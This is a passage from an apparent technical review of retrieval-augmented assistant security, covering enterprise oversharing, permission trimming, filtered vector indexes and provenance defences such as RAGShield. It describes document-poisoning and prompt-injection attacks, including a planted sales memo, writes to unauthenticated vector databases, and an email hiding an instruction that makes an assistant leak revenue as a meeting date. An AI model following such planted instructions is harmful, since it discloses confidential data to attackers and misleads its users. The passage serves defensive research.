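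The precise figures in circulation are weak evidence. Copilot Consulting, a consultancy, claims that 73% of organisations using Microsoft 365 have at least one SharePoint site open to "Everyone", citing research it does not name. Even if the figure is right, the open site could contain nothing sensitive. Palmer (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns*, reports a survey by the software vendor CoreView in which two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot for fear of exposing confidential data. The survey measured that fear and did not count overshared files. Nobody independent appears to have published such a count, so the evidence supports calling oversharing common but does not support a specific percentage.

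In August 2024, Zenity Labs reported finding more than 1,000 chatbots belonging to Fortune 500 companies that anyone on the internet could use without logging in. The companies had built them with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making custom assistants, and Zenity extracted sensitive data, such as legal documents. This count also comes from a vendor, and Zenity's summary does not state how many bots it examined or how many of the open ones revealed anything sensitive.

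Without a login, there are no user permissions for the bot to apply, so a visitor may get whatever the bot can read. But the visitor can only ask questions, and Zenity's count is not evidence that strangers could add documents to these companies' files.

### Databases without a password

An exposed vector database is more dangerous in this respect. In April 2025, the security company UpGuard (2025) scanned the internet for Chroma, an open-source vector database, and found 1,170 reachable installations. Of these, 406 (35%) returned data to an anonymous visitor.

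Most of the 406 seemed to be experiments with little unique data. Others appeared to supply real chatbots with information such as details of flats and hotels, and one contained customer-support conversations. The 35% figure covers only databases already reachable from the internet, so it can't be applied to Chroma installations in general.

Dark Reading's *Hundreds of LLM Servers Expose Corporate, Health & Other Online Data* describes a smaller search by a security researcher named Deutsch. He found about 30 vector databases that required no authentication and held clearly sensitive data, including an engineering company's private emails and patient information used by a medical chatbot.

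Chroma requires no password unless the operator turns on authentication. According to Orca Security, another vendor, every major vector database supports authentication, so the exposures come from how people set up the databases. *SoK* (2026), a scholarly review of privacy risks in RAG, calls such misconfigured access an "overlooked risk".

UpGuard also staged an attack on an open Chroma database. It uploaded misleading documents, deleted correct ones and replaced others with text that sent users to a site under the attacker's control. An attacker with this access doesn't need Eve's write access to a shared drive, because they can put text straight into the index and remove the genuine text that would have competed with it. UpGuard did not report testing how many of the 406 databases would have accepted such changes, but anonymous users can generally read and write when authentication is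 off.

Restricting access to a database does not establish where its stored text came from. *VectorSmuggle*, a 2026 paper on attacks against stored vectors, surveys the major vector databases and reports that they control access and log queries, but that none verifies an entry's origin when serving it to a user.

### The confidential emails that Copilot summarised

In addition to access lists, many companies put sensitivity labels such as "Confidential" on files and emails, then write a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that stops Copilot from using anything with that label, even for people who are allowed to read it.

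This barrier failed in early 2026. Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that an error in Microsoft's code caused Copilot Chat to summarise labelled emails from users' Sent Items and Drafts folders despite the rule. Customers reported the problem on 21 January, and Microsoft issued a service advisory on 3 February. According to The Stack, Microsoft began deploying a patch within three hours of logging the fault but was still monitoring the rollout on 19 February. TechInformed found that the public copies of Microsoft's incident notices do not give the number of organisations or emails affected.

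Microsoft told The Stack that the users had written the emails themselves, and that nobody gained access to information they were not already authorised to see. *Microsoft Copilot Chat exposes confidential emails of users* (Shrivastava, 2026) reports that England's National Health Service, whose IT support site carried a notice about the fault, also said that the emails stayed with their authors and that no patient data had leaked. On these accounts, the emails were correctly in their authors' candidate sets C(u) and a separate rule should then have excluded them, so the fault was not oversharing or a failure of permission trimming.

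The fault still matters for oversharing because a company may rely on labels to protect files whose access lists are too broad. If a label-based rule failed for an overshared file, Copilot could use the file in answers for everyone with access to it. The known fault did not affect overshared files.

Labels can also fail without any error in the code. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, warns that a "Highly Confidential" label does not by itself keep Copilot out of a file. Either the label must restrict what users can do with the file, or a DLP rule for Copilot must refer to the label. Unlabelled files are another gap. Microsoft plans a control that would keep unlabelled files and emails out of answers from Cowork, one of its AI tools, if they have already been classified as sensitive. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled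 Sensitive Files and Emails from Cowork* (2026) gives January 2027 as the estimated release date.

None of this would stop a planted document, and it might help one. Suppose Alice's sales memo is labeled "Confidential" and Eve's false copy has no label. The rule would keep Alice's memo out of the prompt, leaving Copilot with only Eve's version. Eve's first attempt, which failed because Bob saw both accounts, might then succeed without any instruction to ignore other documents.

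Bob might get a hint that something was missing. When Office 365 IT Pros tested a working rule with an email about a fictitious "Project Bunny", Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose its contents. Nobody appears to have tested what Copilot does when an unlabelled document also answers the question.

### From leaked secrets to planted documents

Apart from UpGuard's staged attack, all this evidence concerns read access. It shows, with varying reliability, that people can see material their employer meant to keep from them. For planted documents, it matters more who can add a file to a place that many people read, or share one with many people, and none of the published figures measure this.

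The settings themselves show how a planted file could spread:

| Loose setting | What happens to a secret | What happens to a planted file |
|---|---|---|
| A site that every employee can read | Any employee's assistant can use it | It reaches every employee, provided the attacker may add files to the site |
| Sharing with "Everyone except external users" | Any employee's assistant can use it | It reaches every employee, provided the attacker may share with that group |
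| A company-wide link | It reaches employees who click the link | It reaches employees who click the link |
| A vector database without authentication | Anyone on the internet can copy it | Anyone on the internet can add it and delete genuine text |

A company-wide link grants no access until an employee clicks on it, according to Orchestry, a vendor of Microsoft 365 management tools. This makes it less useful to an attacker than its name suggests.

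The benefit of a wider audience depends on the question. Let R be the set of people who may read a planted document. If each person asks the targeted question at most once, the expected number of people who get the false answer is

Σ over u in R of P(u asks) × P(in u's top-k) × P(prevails).

In an invented company of 10,000 people, 1% ask about the travel allowance each month, and the planted text gets into the answer half the time. Sharing the file with a team of 20 would mislead about one person every ten months on average, while sharing it with the whole company would mislead 50 people a month. Perhaps only Bob and Carol ever ask about the Lisbon budget, so sharing a planted file about it company-wide would mislead almost nobody else, and it would expose the false figure to colleagues who might notice it.

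The permission settings that expose secrets would probably also widen the reach of a planted document, if the attacker has the right to write or share files. But the percentage of files that are overshared cannot be used to estimate the percentage of readers who would be misled. Everyone may be able to read a site that only three people can add to, and an employee with appropriate permissions may still be able to write to a folder that her whole department uses.

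Broad reading rights can also hinder an attack, because they let more genuine documents compete with the planted one, as in Zhang and colleagues' expanded corpora. A company that restricts access to its genuine budget files but lets everyone share new ones could therefore make Eve's attack easier, though nobody appears to have tested this with real permissions.

### When several people see one answer

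So far, each answer has had one reader, but an assistant that drafts an email reply or revises a shared document writes for several people, who may have different permissions. In their position paper *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, Microsoft researchers Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) ask whose permissions should apply.

They illustrate the problem with an attacker who can only send emails. He emails an employee to ask her to suggest a day for a meeting, and hides an instruction in the message for her assistant to look up Project X's revenue in millions and propose that number as the day of the month. She asks the assistant to draft a reply. It searches her mailbox with her permissions, finds that the revenue is $7 million, and writes, "Sure, how about 7th May?" She reads the draft, sees nothing wrong and sends it.

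The same trick can work in a document with several authors. One author hides an instruction in the text, and a colleague later asks the assistant to improve the draft. The assistant puts a fact from the colleague's private files in an innocent-looking sentence, which the first author can then read. Bhatt and colleagues describe both attacks step by step but give no success rates.

Filters are a poor defence here, they argue, because a meeting date looks harmless and the instruction itself could be legitimate. The employee's manager might well ask for the revenue of Project X. What separates the two requests is who will receive the answer. Their rule is that the assistant may use a document only if every participant is allowed to read it. For a group of participants P, the candidate set becomes

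C(P) = ⋂ C(u), taken over every u in P,

which contains only the chunks that all of them may read. If an email has a third person in copy, the assistant must check that person's permissions too. In a shared document, it must check everyone who can read the document.

Enforcement depends on whether a person reviews the text. If the employee approves each draft, the assistant can ask for her explicit consent before it uses a document that the recipient isn't allowed to read. A request to use the Project X accounts to suggest a meeting date should make her suspicious. If the assistant sends replies without review, it must leave such documents out.

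Limiting the assistant to files the recipient can read would make it less useful. An outside correspondent can read almost none of a company's files, so the assistant could use very little when replying to one. It could instead ask the employee for consent to use other files, but someone who gets such requests all day may stop reading them.

Bhatt and colleagues apply the same principle to fine-tuning, in which a company trains a model further on its own documents. Since the trained model could reveal any of these documents, only people who can read all of them may use it. The company must therefore find a group of people who can all read every document in some set. Finding the group and set that cover the most person-document pairs is computationally hard. Their shortcut starts from each access list in turn, collects every document that everyone on the list can read, adds anyone else who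 can read all of those documents, and keeps the largest result. Microsoft uses an initial version of this in Copilot Tuning. The paper reports no deployment of the rule for retrieval.

The rule prevents leaks but does not check whether documents are true, and its effect on a planted document depends on how widely the attacker shares it. In the Lisbon example, only Bob could read Eve's file. If Bob and Carol asked about the budget in a shared conversation, the rule would exclude the file because Carol may not read it. But if Eve had shared the file with the whole company, it would stay in C(P) whoever joined. Adding participants could then remove genuine documents but not Eve's. If Dan joined, for example, the rule would exclude the budget note that confirms Alice's figure, because Dan may not read it.

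The rule also depends on accurate access lists. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that the lists may contain errors and leave finding and correcting them to future work.

### Clean up first, or assume exposure?

Companies disagree about how much oversharing they can fix before they turn an assistant on. Syskit, which sells permission-management tools, takes the strictest view. Its *Oversharing and Microsoft 365 Copilot* calls correct permissions "the best and only way to guarantee a secure Copilot deployment" and describes other controls as refinements or a "band-aid".

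Microsoft also recommends reducing oversharing, but while deploying Copilot. Microsoft (2025) claims that a company can sometimes deploy Copilot to everyone within two to four weeks this way. It offers no data for the claim and concedes elsewhere that the work "can take a while". In the meantime, administrators can limit Copilot's search to a list of approved sites or hide particular sites from it.

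Bargury doubts that restricting access can keep up. Keeping sensitive data away from agents is "like playing a game of Whac-a-Mole", he told Fortune, as People Matters reports. He recommends assuming that agents will find the data, and focusing on detecting when they do and reacting quickly. His company sells such monitoring, just as Syskit sells the clean-up.

The two sides are closer than their slogans suggest. Bargury recommends several layers of defence, and the last phase of Microsoft's plan is continuous monitoring (Microsoft, 2024). They disagree mainly about how much a company can safely leave unfixed when it deploys the assistant. For secrets, the case for cleaning up the worst sites first is strong, because even a fast response comes too late once an employee has read a redundancy list.

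*Beyond Zero* (2026) proposes having an AI system maintain the permissions. The system would combine personnel and project records with an analysis of each file's contents to keep track of who currently needs access to which files. This could correct permission drift faster than yearly reviews by site owners. But if the system classifies files by reading them, an attacker might be able to mislead it with planted text too.

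Leak monitoring and clean-up tools both need a different target to catch planted documents. Leak monitoring looks for unusual access, such as a marketing assistant opening the payroll file. A sales director whose assistant retrieves a sales memo looks normal, even if Eve wrote the memo. Clean-up tools can also miss planted documents when administrators use them to look for sensitive content, since a false travel allowance isn't sensitive.

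Administrators could use some of the same tools to look for planted documents. Microsoft scheduled a report for August 2026 that lists individual files shared with everyone in a company. An administrator could check who had added each file and whether that person had the authority to set the travel allowance. The report would still miss Eve's file if she had shared it only with Bob.

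## Filtering search results by the permissions of the person asking

An accurate access list affects an assistant's answers only if the search step applies it to each question. The usual method, permission trimming, removes results that the person asking isn't allowed to read. How much this helps against planted text depends partly on whether the system trims before or after ranking and how old its copy of the permissions is.

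### From access list to search result

Azure AI Search, the Microsoft service mentioned earlier, is a well-documented example. Before May 2025, developers who wanted trimming had to write it themselves. As Microsoft described it, they had to untangle groups nested inside other groups and adjust the code whenever somebody's role changed. The company then introduced built-in support as a preview. It works like this:

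1. When a document enters the index, its access list goes in too. An application that uploads text can fill in two extra fields, one for users and one for groups. Microsoft requires the fixed identifiers from its account directory here, not email addresses.
2. When Bob asks a question, the service takes his identifier from the token that comes with the query. According to Microsoft, it then looks up his groups in the directory.
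3. The service returns only chunks whose lists include Bob or one of his groups.
4. When somebody changes a document's permissions, the company has to update the copy in the index.

To put the third step in symbols, let U(c) and G(c) be the users and groups on the stored list of chunk c, and let G(u) be the groups that user u belongs to. Then c is in the candidate set C(u) exactly when

u ∈ U(c) or G(u) ∩ G(c) ≠ ∅.

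Some parts of this test can be more out of date than others. Azure AI Search looks up G(u) at the time of the query, so if a manager removes Bob from the finance group, he should lose access to the group's files with his next question. But U(c) and G(c) are copies stored in the index. If the manager instead removes the finance group from a SharePoint file's permission list, Bob can still retrieve the file until the new list reaches the index. Microsoft promises that the results will match SharePoint's permissions only after that update.

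Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers a similar service called Bedrock Managed Knowledge Base. It works out group memberships from its last crawl of SharePoint, so Bob would keep his access after either change until a later crawl.

The copied permissions can also be incomplete. A directory in Azure Data Lake Storage, Microsoft's store for large file collections, can have up to 32 entries on its access list, and Microsoft warns that the search service might not enforce permissions beyond such limits. If the missing entries grant read access, some people will not get genuine evidence they are entitled to see. Microsoft's *Use an ADLS Gen2 indexer to ingest permission metadata* adds that the service ignores attribute-based conditions, such as a rule based on a file's project tag. A company that relies on such rules needs another way to apply them to search results.

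Companies with a different identity system can store their own identity strings with the text and filter on those, as Microsoft suggests. The application must then supply the right strings with every document and every query.

### Filtering before or after ranking

Suppose Bob asks for the approved budget of the Lisbon office, and k is 10. Of the ten highest-scoring chunks in the whole index, eight come from board papers that Bob isn't allowed to read, one from Alice's report and one from Eve's planted file.

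If the system ranks first, it fetches these ten chunks, discards the eight from the board papers and gives the model the other two, so Eve's text is half of the evidence. If the system filters first, it ranks only what Bob may read, and eight other chunks take the places the board chunks would have filled.

| Order | Chunks given to the model | Genuine | Planted | Planted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
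| Rank, then filter | 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Filter, then rank | 10 | 9 | 1 | 10% |

The real difference may be smaller than these shares suggest, because the eight extra chunks ranked below the top ten and some may not mention the budget. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with expanded corpora, the texts that protected the answer stated it correctly. A small planted share isn't necessarily safe either, since *DenialRAG* often changed an answer with one planted passage out of five.

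Filtering first also has a drawback. Let D be the whole index. Then

TopK(q, D) ∩ C(u) ⊆ TopK(q, C(u)),

because if fewer than k chunks in the whole index outrank a given chunk, fewer than k permitted chunks can outrank it. Any planted chunk that gets through when the system ranks first will therefore also get through when it filters first. The reverse isn't true. If Eve's file came eleventh, behind ten board chunks, ranking first would keep it out, while filtering first would put it at the top of Bob's evidence. Target exposure can therefore be higher with filtering first, although the planted text usually has more genuine text to compete with. In this case, ranking first would protect Bob from Eve only by leaving him with no evidence at all.

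A system that ranks first can still fill all ten places if it fetches more candidates than it needs. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, calculate how many more from an inflation factor, which for a single shared index is

λ = ⌈|D| / |C(u)|⌉.

If Bob may read a fifth of the index, λ is 5 and the system fetches 50 candidates to get about 10 he may read. If he may read 1%, it needs about 1,000. These estimates assume permitted chunks are spread evenly through the ranking. In the Lisbon example, the best matches are concentrated in board papers, so 50 candidates might not be enough.

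Large indexes make filtering harder because the software rarely compares a question with every chunk. A common type of index, HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), links each chunk's vector to similar ones. The search follows these links towards the question and keeps a limited list of the best candidates so far. If the person asking isn't allowed to read most of those candidates, the search can end before finding all the good results they are allowed to read.

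Han and colleagues measured recall, the share of the ten best permitted results that a search finds. Recall for a shared index filtered after the search fell to 0.90–0.93 when the questions most resembled documents outside the user's permissions. Recall for ACORN-1, which applies the filter while following links in the index, stayed below 0.40 whatever the questions resembled. Separate indexes for each role kept recall at 0.99 or higher.

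The tests contained no planted text. A chunk that an attacker has worded to match the question would probably be among the easiest to find, so the chunks a search misses are more likely to be genuine.

### Separate indexes and what they cost

The simplest way to filter before searching is to build a separate index for each role. When someone in Finance asks a question, the search covers only what Finance may read. But a document that five roles may read must be copied into five indexes.

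Zhong and colleagues compared separate indexes with one shared index, using a million Wikipedia passages, 1,000 invented users and 100 roles. An index for each role took 3.5 to 7 times the storage of the shared index, depending on how the roles overlapped. In the most complex case, an index for each combination of roles took 408 times as much. These finer indexes were somewhat faster, but in the researchers' experience, using more than 50 times the memory typically less than doubled the speed.

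HoneyBee is a compromise that divides the documents into overlapping partitions, duplicating some chunks within a memory limit that the administrator sets. A lookup table lists the partitions that together contain everything a user may read. HoneyBee searches those partitions, removes any results the user may not read and merges the rest.

Han and colleagues divide the documents more finely. They first group documents with exactly the same set of permitted roles into blocks, then combine blocks in two ways. Suppose both Finance and HR may read the travel policy. Copying the policy's block into Finance's index uses more storage, but Finance can then search a single index and read everything in it. Merging the policy with Finance's private files uses no extra storage, but HR's searches then have to go through those files and filter them out.

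The system has two versions, Veda and EffVeda. Veda considers many combinations and prioritizes copying until it has used up its storage budget. EffVeda takes shortcuts, and on a million vectors it planned the layout in 2 to 4 seconds, while Veda took between 77 seconds and 22 minutes.

Both versions first search the indexes in which the user may read everything. The system then searches a mixed index more deeply only if it could contain something closer to the question than the tenth-best result from that first search. In at least 68% of visits to a mixed index, the deeper search was unnecessary.

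| Layout | Storage (one shared index = 1) | Measured speed |
|---|---|---|
| One index per role | 3.5–7 in the tests of Zhong and colleagues; 5.3–15.1 in those of Han and colleagues | Usually close to the fastest |
| HoneyBee | 1.24 | Up to 13.5 times as fast as filtering a shared index after the search |
| Veda | 1.1 | 8.7–42.6 times as fast as HoneyBee |
| EffVeda | 1.1 | 8.5–32.6 times as fast as HoneyBee |

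The speeds come from different experiments and can't be multiplied together. HoneyBee's best result used 24% extra memory, but Han and colleagues allowed it only 10% when they compared it with their own systems. They also estimated how much computation searches would need with more memory, and their systems were still ahead, but by less. SIEVE, an older system that builds indexes for the filters used most in past queries, came closer, though Veda was still 2.2 to 5.6 times as fast as SIEVE.

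Both teams used computer-generated permissions, and the benefit depends heavily on how those permissions are structured. In an earlier version of their paper, Zhong and colleagues reported that HoneyBee was six times as fast as filtering after the search when the roles formed a company hierarchy. When documents were assigned randomly, it was only 1.3 times as fast, even with more storage. When users had up to nine roles each, they could read 28.5% of the documents on average, and even separate indexes for each role were barely faster than filtering after the search.

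Han and colleagues similarly found that their systems performed about as well as SIEVE for people with several roles, and they sent questions from anyone who could read more than 80% of the data to an ordinary shared index.

The main security benefit of a faster search is that a company has less reason to filter a short list of results afterwards. All these layouts aim to return the same evidence, TopK(q, C(u)), so a planted file that Bob is allowed to read should get the same rank in each. Duplication makes the clean-up harder because, if Eve's file is in several indexes, the company has to remove every copy.

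### Letting a language model judge access

These systems all need an access list for every document. In *ARBITER*, Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could instead enforce permissions from a plain description of each role. Their system has the model list the roles that might reasonably ask the question, and refuses to answer if the user's role isn't among them. Otherwise, it adds the role to the search query so that suitable documents rank higher, and the model writes an answer. A separate program compares the answer with the retrieved text, and the language model then checks whether someone in the user's role may see the answer.

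Companies rarely share their internal documents for such tests, so the team used the game Dungeons & Dragons, in which only certain kinds of character can cast each spell. The corpus contained 603 spell descriptions. The test had 389 questions, and the system was supposed to refuse 261 and answer 128. For comparison, the researchers also ran a static filter that checked whether each spell's labels included the user's role.

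The evaluation compared ARBITER with the static filter using F1, which combines precision (the share of refusals that were correct) and recall (the share of forbidden questions that the system refused). Across four models, ARBITER scored between 0.83 and 0.89, and the static filter scored 0.93 or 0.94. With the model that gave ARBITER its highest score, the static filter scored 0.93.

The underlying rates imply that the best version of ARBITER let through about 23 of the 261 forbidden questions, while the static filter let through about 5. Both also refused roughly a quarter of the questions they should have answered. Lorenzo and colleagues accept that a gap of this size may rule out their method for classified or tightly regulated material.

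The paper attributes the static filter's errors to other parts of the system. Sometimes a minimum similarity score excluded the right document, and sometimes the model answered from what it had learned about the game in training. A model wouldn't have learned a company's unpublished budget in training, so an exact filter would probably leak less in an office than it did in this test.

The researchers didn't test planted text, but ARBITER's checks would probably miss it. If Eve's file is among the results, an answer that repeats her figure agrees with the retrieved text, so it can pass the comparison. Adding Bob's role to the query might help Eve, since a file that mentions "sales directors" would resemble his question more closely.

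### When the labels are wrong

A static filter is only as accurate as its labels, and the ARBITER experiments assumed that the labels were correct. To see the effect of wrong labels, suppose Bob may read 1,000 of the 10,000 chunks in an index, and errors reverse a random 5% or 10% of the decisions about what he may read.

| Decisions reversed | Permitted chunks Bob loses | Forbidden chunks he gains | Forbidden share of what he can search |
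|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 450 | 32% |
| 10% | 100 | 900 | 50% |

The forbidden share is much larger than the error rate because there were nine times as many forbidden chunks as permitted ones to begin with. If a is the share of the index that Bob may read and e is the error rate, the forbidden share is

(1 − a)e / [(1 − a)e + a(1 − e)].

Errors on this scale would be disastrous for confidentiality, but if they were random, they would be less useful to an attacker who needs to get one particular file to Bob. With a 5% error rate, a file Bob isn't permitted to read has only a 5% chance of reaching him, and each genuine document he relies on has a 5% chance of being missing from his results.

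However, real errors tend to come in groups. Permission drift often affects a whole folder or site, so one mistake could open a planted file to an entire department, or keep Bob from seeing any document that contradicts it. An attacker who can edit the labels would need to change only one.

### Permissions built into the vectors

Another approach, geometric access control, builds the permissions into the vectors instead of storing them as labels in the database. Each access policy has its own secret transformation, such as a rotation. A trusted server applies it to documents when they enter the index and to questions from people covered by the policy. A question then scores highly only against documents transformed in the same way.

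Nouyep, Puys and Salva (2026), in *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality*, analyse several of these methods. One adds an "anchor" to each vector, a block of numbers that is different for each policy. Let x be the ordinary similarity between a question and a document, and M the strength of the anchor. In a simplified version without added noise, the score is

(x + M²) / (1 + M²) if the policies match, and y / (1 + M²) if they don't,

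where y is the similarity that remains between the transformed vectors without their anchors. Since x is never below −1 and y is never above 1, every document under the matching policy outranks every other document whenever M² > 2. With M² = 3, for example, the lowest possible score for a match is 0.5 and the highest for a mismatch is 0.25.

In experiments with three embedding models, the methods kept policies well separated without ruining search quality. They were much worse at keeping the vectors secret. The researchers assumed that a user colludes with the database provider to obtain pairs of original and transformed vectors from a policy that doesn't cover that user. With a few hundred pairs, the user could recover other original vectors. The user could also forge a query that worked under that policy, but this took more effort, especially with longer vectors. The transformed vectors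 could also reveal which policy a document belonged to.

The M² > 2 condition ranks permitted documents first but doesn't remove the others. If Dan's policy covers only three chunks and k is 10, the other seven results are documents he isn't allowed to read, unless the system also rejects low-scoring documents or checks permissions separately.

Nouyep and colleagues do not analyze planted documents, but the formula suggests how one would rank under the right policy. The score for a match rises with x, so documents within a policy stay in the same order. With M² = 3, Eve's 0.88 becomes 0.97 and Alice's 0.82 becomes 0.955, so Eve's file still ranks first.

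### What trimming does to planted text

Trimming confines a planted document to the people who may read it. Suppose an attacker takes over the account of a warehouse worker who can save files only to the warehouse's site. A false payroll document saved there can't reach the finance department if nobody in Finance may read that site. This benefit is greatest where few people can share files widely.

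The attacks described so far avoid this limit by putting the text where the victim may read it.

| Planted text | May the victim read it? | Does trimming remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| False sales report that Eve shares with Bob | Yes | No |
| Outsider's email with false bank details | Yes, it is in her inbox | No |
| Message in a public Slack channel | Yes, like every member of the workspace | No |
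| Comment on a public website | Yes, like everyone | No |
| False payroll document on the warehouse site | No | Yes |
| Text written directly into an open vector database | Depends on the access list stored with it | Only if that list excludes the victim |

In the last case, the attacker may also be able to write the access list. In Azure's upload method, the application that supplies the text also supplies its permissions. A compromised application could therefore mark a planted chunk as readable by the whole company, and trimming would enforce those permissions.

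As in Dan's case, trimming also removes genuine documents that might have kept the planted text out. Suppose 20 genuine chunks in the whole index match the question better than Eve's file does, and k is 10:

| Better-matching genuine chunks that the person may read | Rank of Eve's file | In the top ten? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21 | No |
| 10 | 11 | No |
| 9 | 10 | Yes |
| 5 | 6 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | Yes |

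In general, if n genuine chunks would outrank the planted one and a person is allowed to read a share f of them, the planted chunk is retrieved when nf < k. In this example, anyone allowed to read fewer than half of those chunks will receive Eve's file. The same attack can therefore fail against a director with broad access and succeed against a new employee, who is also less likely to recognise a false figure.

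Giving everyone access to everything would solve this problem but expose every confidential document in the index. A company can instead make sure that people who need a particular fact can read an authoritative source for it. If the full budget report is confidential, the finance team could publish the approved total for Lisbon in a short document that all the office's managers may read. The model would then have at least one true statement to compare with Eve's, provided the search retrieves it.

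A system could also warn Bob when the permitted evidence disagrees with documents he may not read, but the warning itself would leak information. If Bob could save files of his own, he could try different figures, repeat his question, and work out the confidential number by seeing which figures triggered a warning.

### Evidence from systems with trimming switched on

Research on RAG security tends to treat leaks and poisoning as separate subjects. *Protection Is Not One Event* classifies 118 defence studies by the main result each measured, and puts blocking unauthorised retrieval and resisting poisoned documents in different groups. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* also separates the two subjects. It lists 42 studies mainly about poisoning the knowledge base or similar stores, but only four whose main defence protects the integrity of that material. Both surveys sort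 studies by their main focus, so an individual study could still cover both subjects.

ConfusedPilot and Zenity's email attack come closest to testing poisoning with permission trimming switched on, because both targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, which limits each user to permitted files. They are good evidence that trimming doesn't stop planted text that the victim is allowed to read. They don't show how much trimming helps or harms overall, because the researchers published no success rates and didn't vary how much the victim could read.

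The missing measurement would not be hard to make. Researchers could take a standard poisoning benchmark, add invented users and roles as Zhong and colleagues did, and repeat the same attack on users allowed to read all, half or a tenth of the genuine documents. If every user could read the planted file, any rise in the attack's success rate would come from trimming away genuine evidence. A second run, with the planted file open to only some users, would measure how many users trimming protects.

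## Vetting documents before they become searchable, and limiting untrusted ones afterwards

Permission trimming leaves Eve's file in Bob's results because Bob may read it. Keeping it out takes a separate permission that governs whose text the assistant may use as evidence. A company can let Eve save her report and let Bob open it, and still not let the assistant base an answer on it. If A(q) is the set of chunks that the company accepts as evidence for question q, the evidence behind user u's answer becomes

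TopK(q, C(u) ∩ A(q)).

C(u) protects confidentiality and A(q) protects integrity. One way to define A(q) is with a rule, such as taking bank details only from the finance department's records. Most questions have no such rule, and nobody has time to read every new document, so researchers have looked for ways to decide automatically which documents to trust.

### Signed and approved sources

*RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) adapts a method from software security, where publishers sign their programs so that users can check who made them and whether anyone has altered them. The system is designed for US government agencies. Each document arrives with a record of its source, a timestamp, and a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text. The source signs all three with a private key. Changing one word changes the hash, and someone without the key cannot sign a new one. The system rejects documents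 whose signature is missing or invalid. It also removes invisible characters and hidden text, and blocks a document if more than 20% of it was hidden.

Each source also has a trust score τ. Federal laws and regulations get 1.0, agency publications 0.8, memos between agencies 0.6, public comments 0.3 and unsigned older material 0.1. The retriever multiplies a document's similarity to the question by τ^α, where the administrator chooses α. Suppose α is 1, Alice's report and the budget note have a trust score of 0.8, and Eve's file has 0.3:

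| Document | Similarity | Trust | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's report | 0.82 | 0.8 | 0.656 |
| Budget note | 0.78 | 0.8 | 0.624 |
| Eve's planted file | 0.88 | 0.3 | 0.264 |

Eve's file drops out of Bob's top two. It would still reach Dan, because he can read no other document that could take second place. RAGShield therefore sets a minimum trust score for sensitive subjects, such as 0.6 for financial questions and 0.8 for legal and medical ones. That minimum is a working definition of A(q), and it would keep Eve's file from reaching Dan too.

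### An insider with a valid signature

Patil tested the system with 500 Wikipedia passages, 200 questions and 63 planted documents. These are the attack success rates, in per cent:

| Attacker | No defence | Signature check only | All checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider without a signature | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Outsider with a forged signature | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Attacker who hides text in a document | 8.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
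| Insider with a valid signature | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| Insider who also writes around the other checks | 11.0 | 11.0 | 0.0 |

The signature check had no effect on attacks by insiders. This is true almost by definition, because a signature shows who vouched for a document, and the system trusted the insiders to vouch. The undefended rates are far below the 60% to 90% in the laboratory studies, probably because each attacker had only 8 to 20 documents to spread over 200 questions. The signatures were simulated, so the zero rates for outsiders mainly confirm that the software rejects what it is designed to reject.

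The insider in this test is more powerful than Eve. A company can give every employee a signing key and still accept budget figures only from the finance team. Eve's valid signature would then be a reason to exclude the report, because it would prove that she wrote it. The 8% result applies to someone on the approved list, or to an attacker who has taken over that person's account. This distinction is inferred from the design, since the experiment had no insider whose key was valid for only some subjects.

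The results for unsigned outsiders suggest that an approved list would also stop the email sender and the public poster, but it would exclude honest emails and forum posts too. That is worthwhile for supplier bank details, but it would remove most of what makes searching useful for a research agent looking for restaurant advice.

Patil also argues that if a company has signed only a share p of its documents, an outsider's success rate should be at most (1 − p) times the undefended rate, but the proof does not establish this bound. An outsider can't add anything to a system that rejects every new unsigned document, whatever p is. If the system still accepts some, one may be enough to change an answer, as the one-document attacks showed, even if 90% of the other documents are signed.

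Patil estimates that signing adds only about 6 milliseconds of computing time per document and 10 per question. The organisational work is greater, because most government documents have no signature, although the US Government Publishing Office already signs those in the Federal Register. Most company files are presumably unsigned too.

### Checking what an insider wrote

To catch insiders, RAGShield compares each new document's embedding with those of existing documents. It flags a document if its similarity to an authoritative one is between 0.55 and 0.92, on the theory that a false version covers the same topic but makes different claims. It also flags documents that have too few close neighbours or are too far from the centre of their topic. These checks produced the zeros for insiders in the last column.

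Eve's report would probably pass all three checks. It is a near-copy of Alice's memo with the figures changed, so its similarity to the memo should be above 0.92, it has a close neighbour, and it sits in the middle of its topic. In one of Patil's own tests, an insider changed a single number in each of 20 existing documents, and the attack succeeded on 17.5% of questions. The checks ran only on new documents, but running them on edits would not have helped, because the altered passages had an average similarity of 0.996 to the originals.

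Patil recommends storing the hash of every approved document, so that any edited document has to be signed again. This would stop an employee who can edit a page but has no signing key, but not the person who signs.

In a later version of the paper, Patil concludes that embeddings are the wrong tool for numbers, since changing $15,000 to $65,000 barely alters what a document is about. The revised defence extracts each figure together with what it describes, compares it with the same figure in other sources, and checks any change against a calendar of expected updates. On 2,742 passages from the US tax authority, this stopped all 430 attacks, while defences based on embeddings let 82% through. But in evasion tests, writing "fifteen thousand", "$15.5K" or "103.3% of last year's amount" evaded the extractor every time.

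The comparison also assumes that most sources are right. If the index held Alice's report, the budget note and Eve's file, the system would reject Eve's figure because the other two documents agree. With only Alice's report and Eve's file, it could detect the disagreement but would need another reason to prefer Alice's figure. Tax figures suit this method unusually well because several official documents repeat them and they change on known dates.

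### Searchable before anyone has checked it

Careful vetting takes time, and users want an assistant to know about a document as soon as somebody saves it. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, propose a compromise in which a new item is searchable at once but disappears if it has not passed vetting by a deadline. An item moves through these states:

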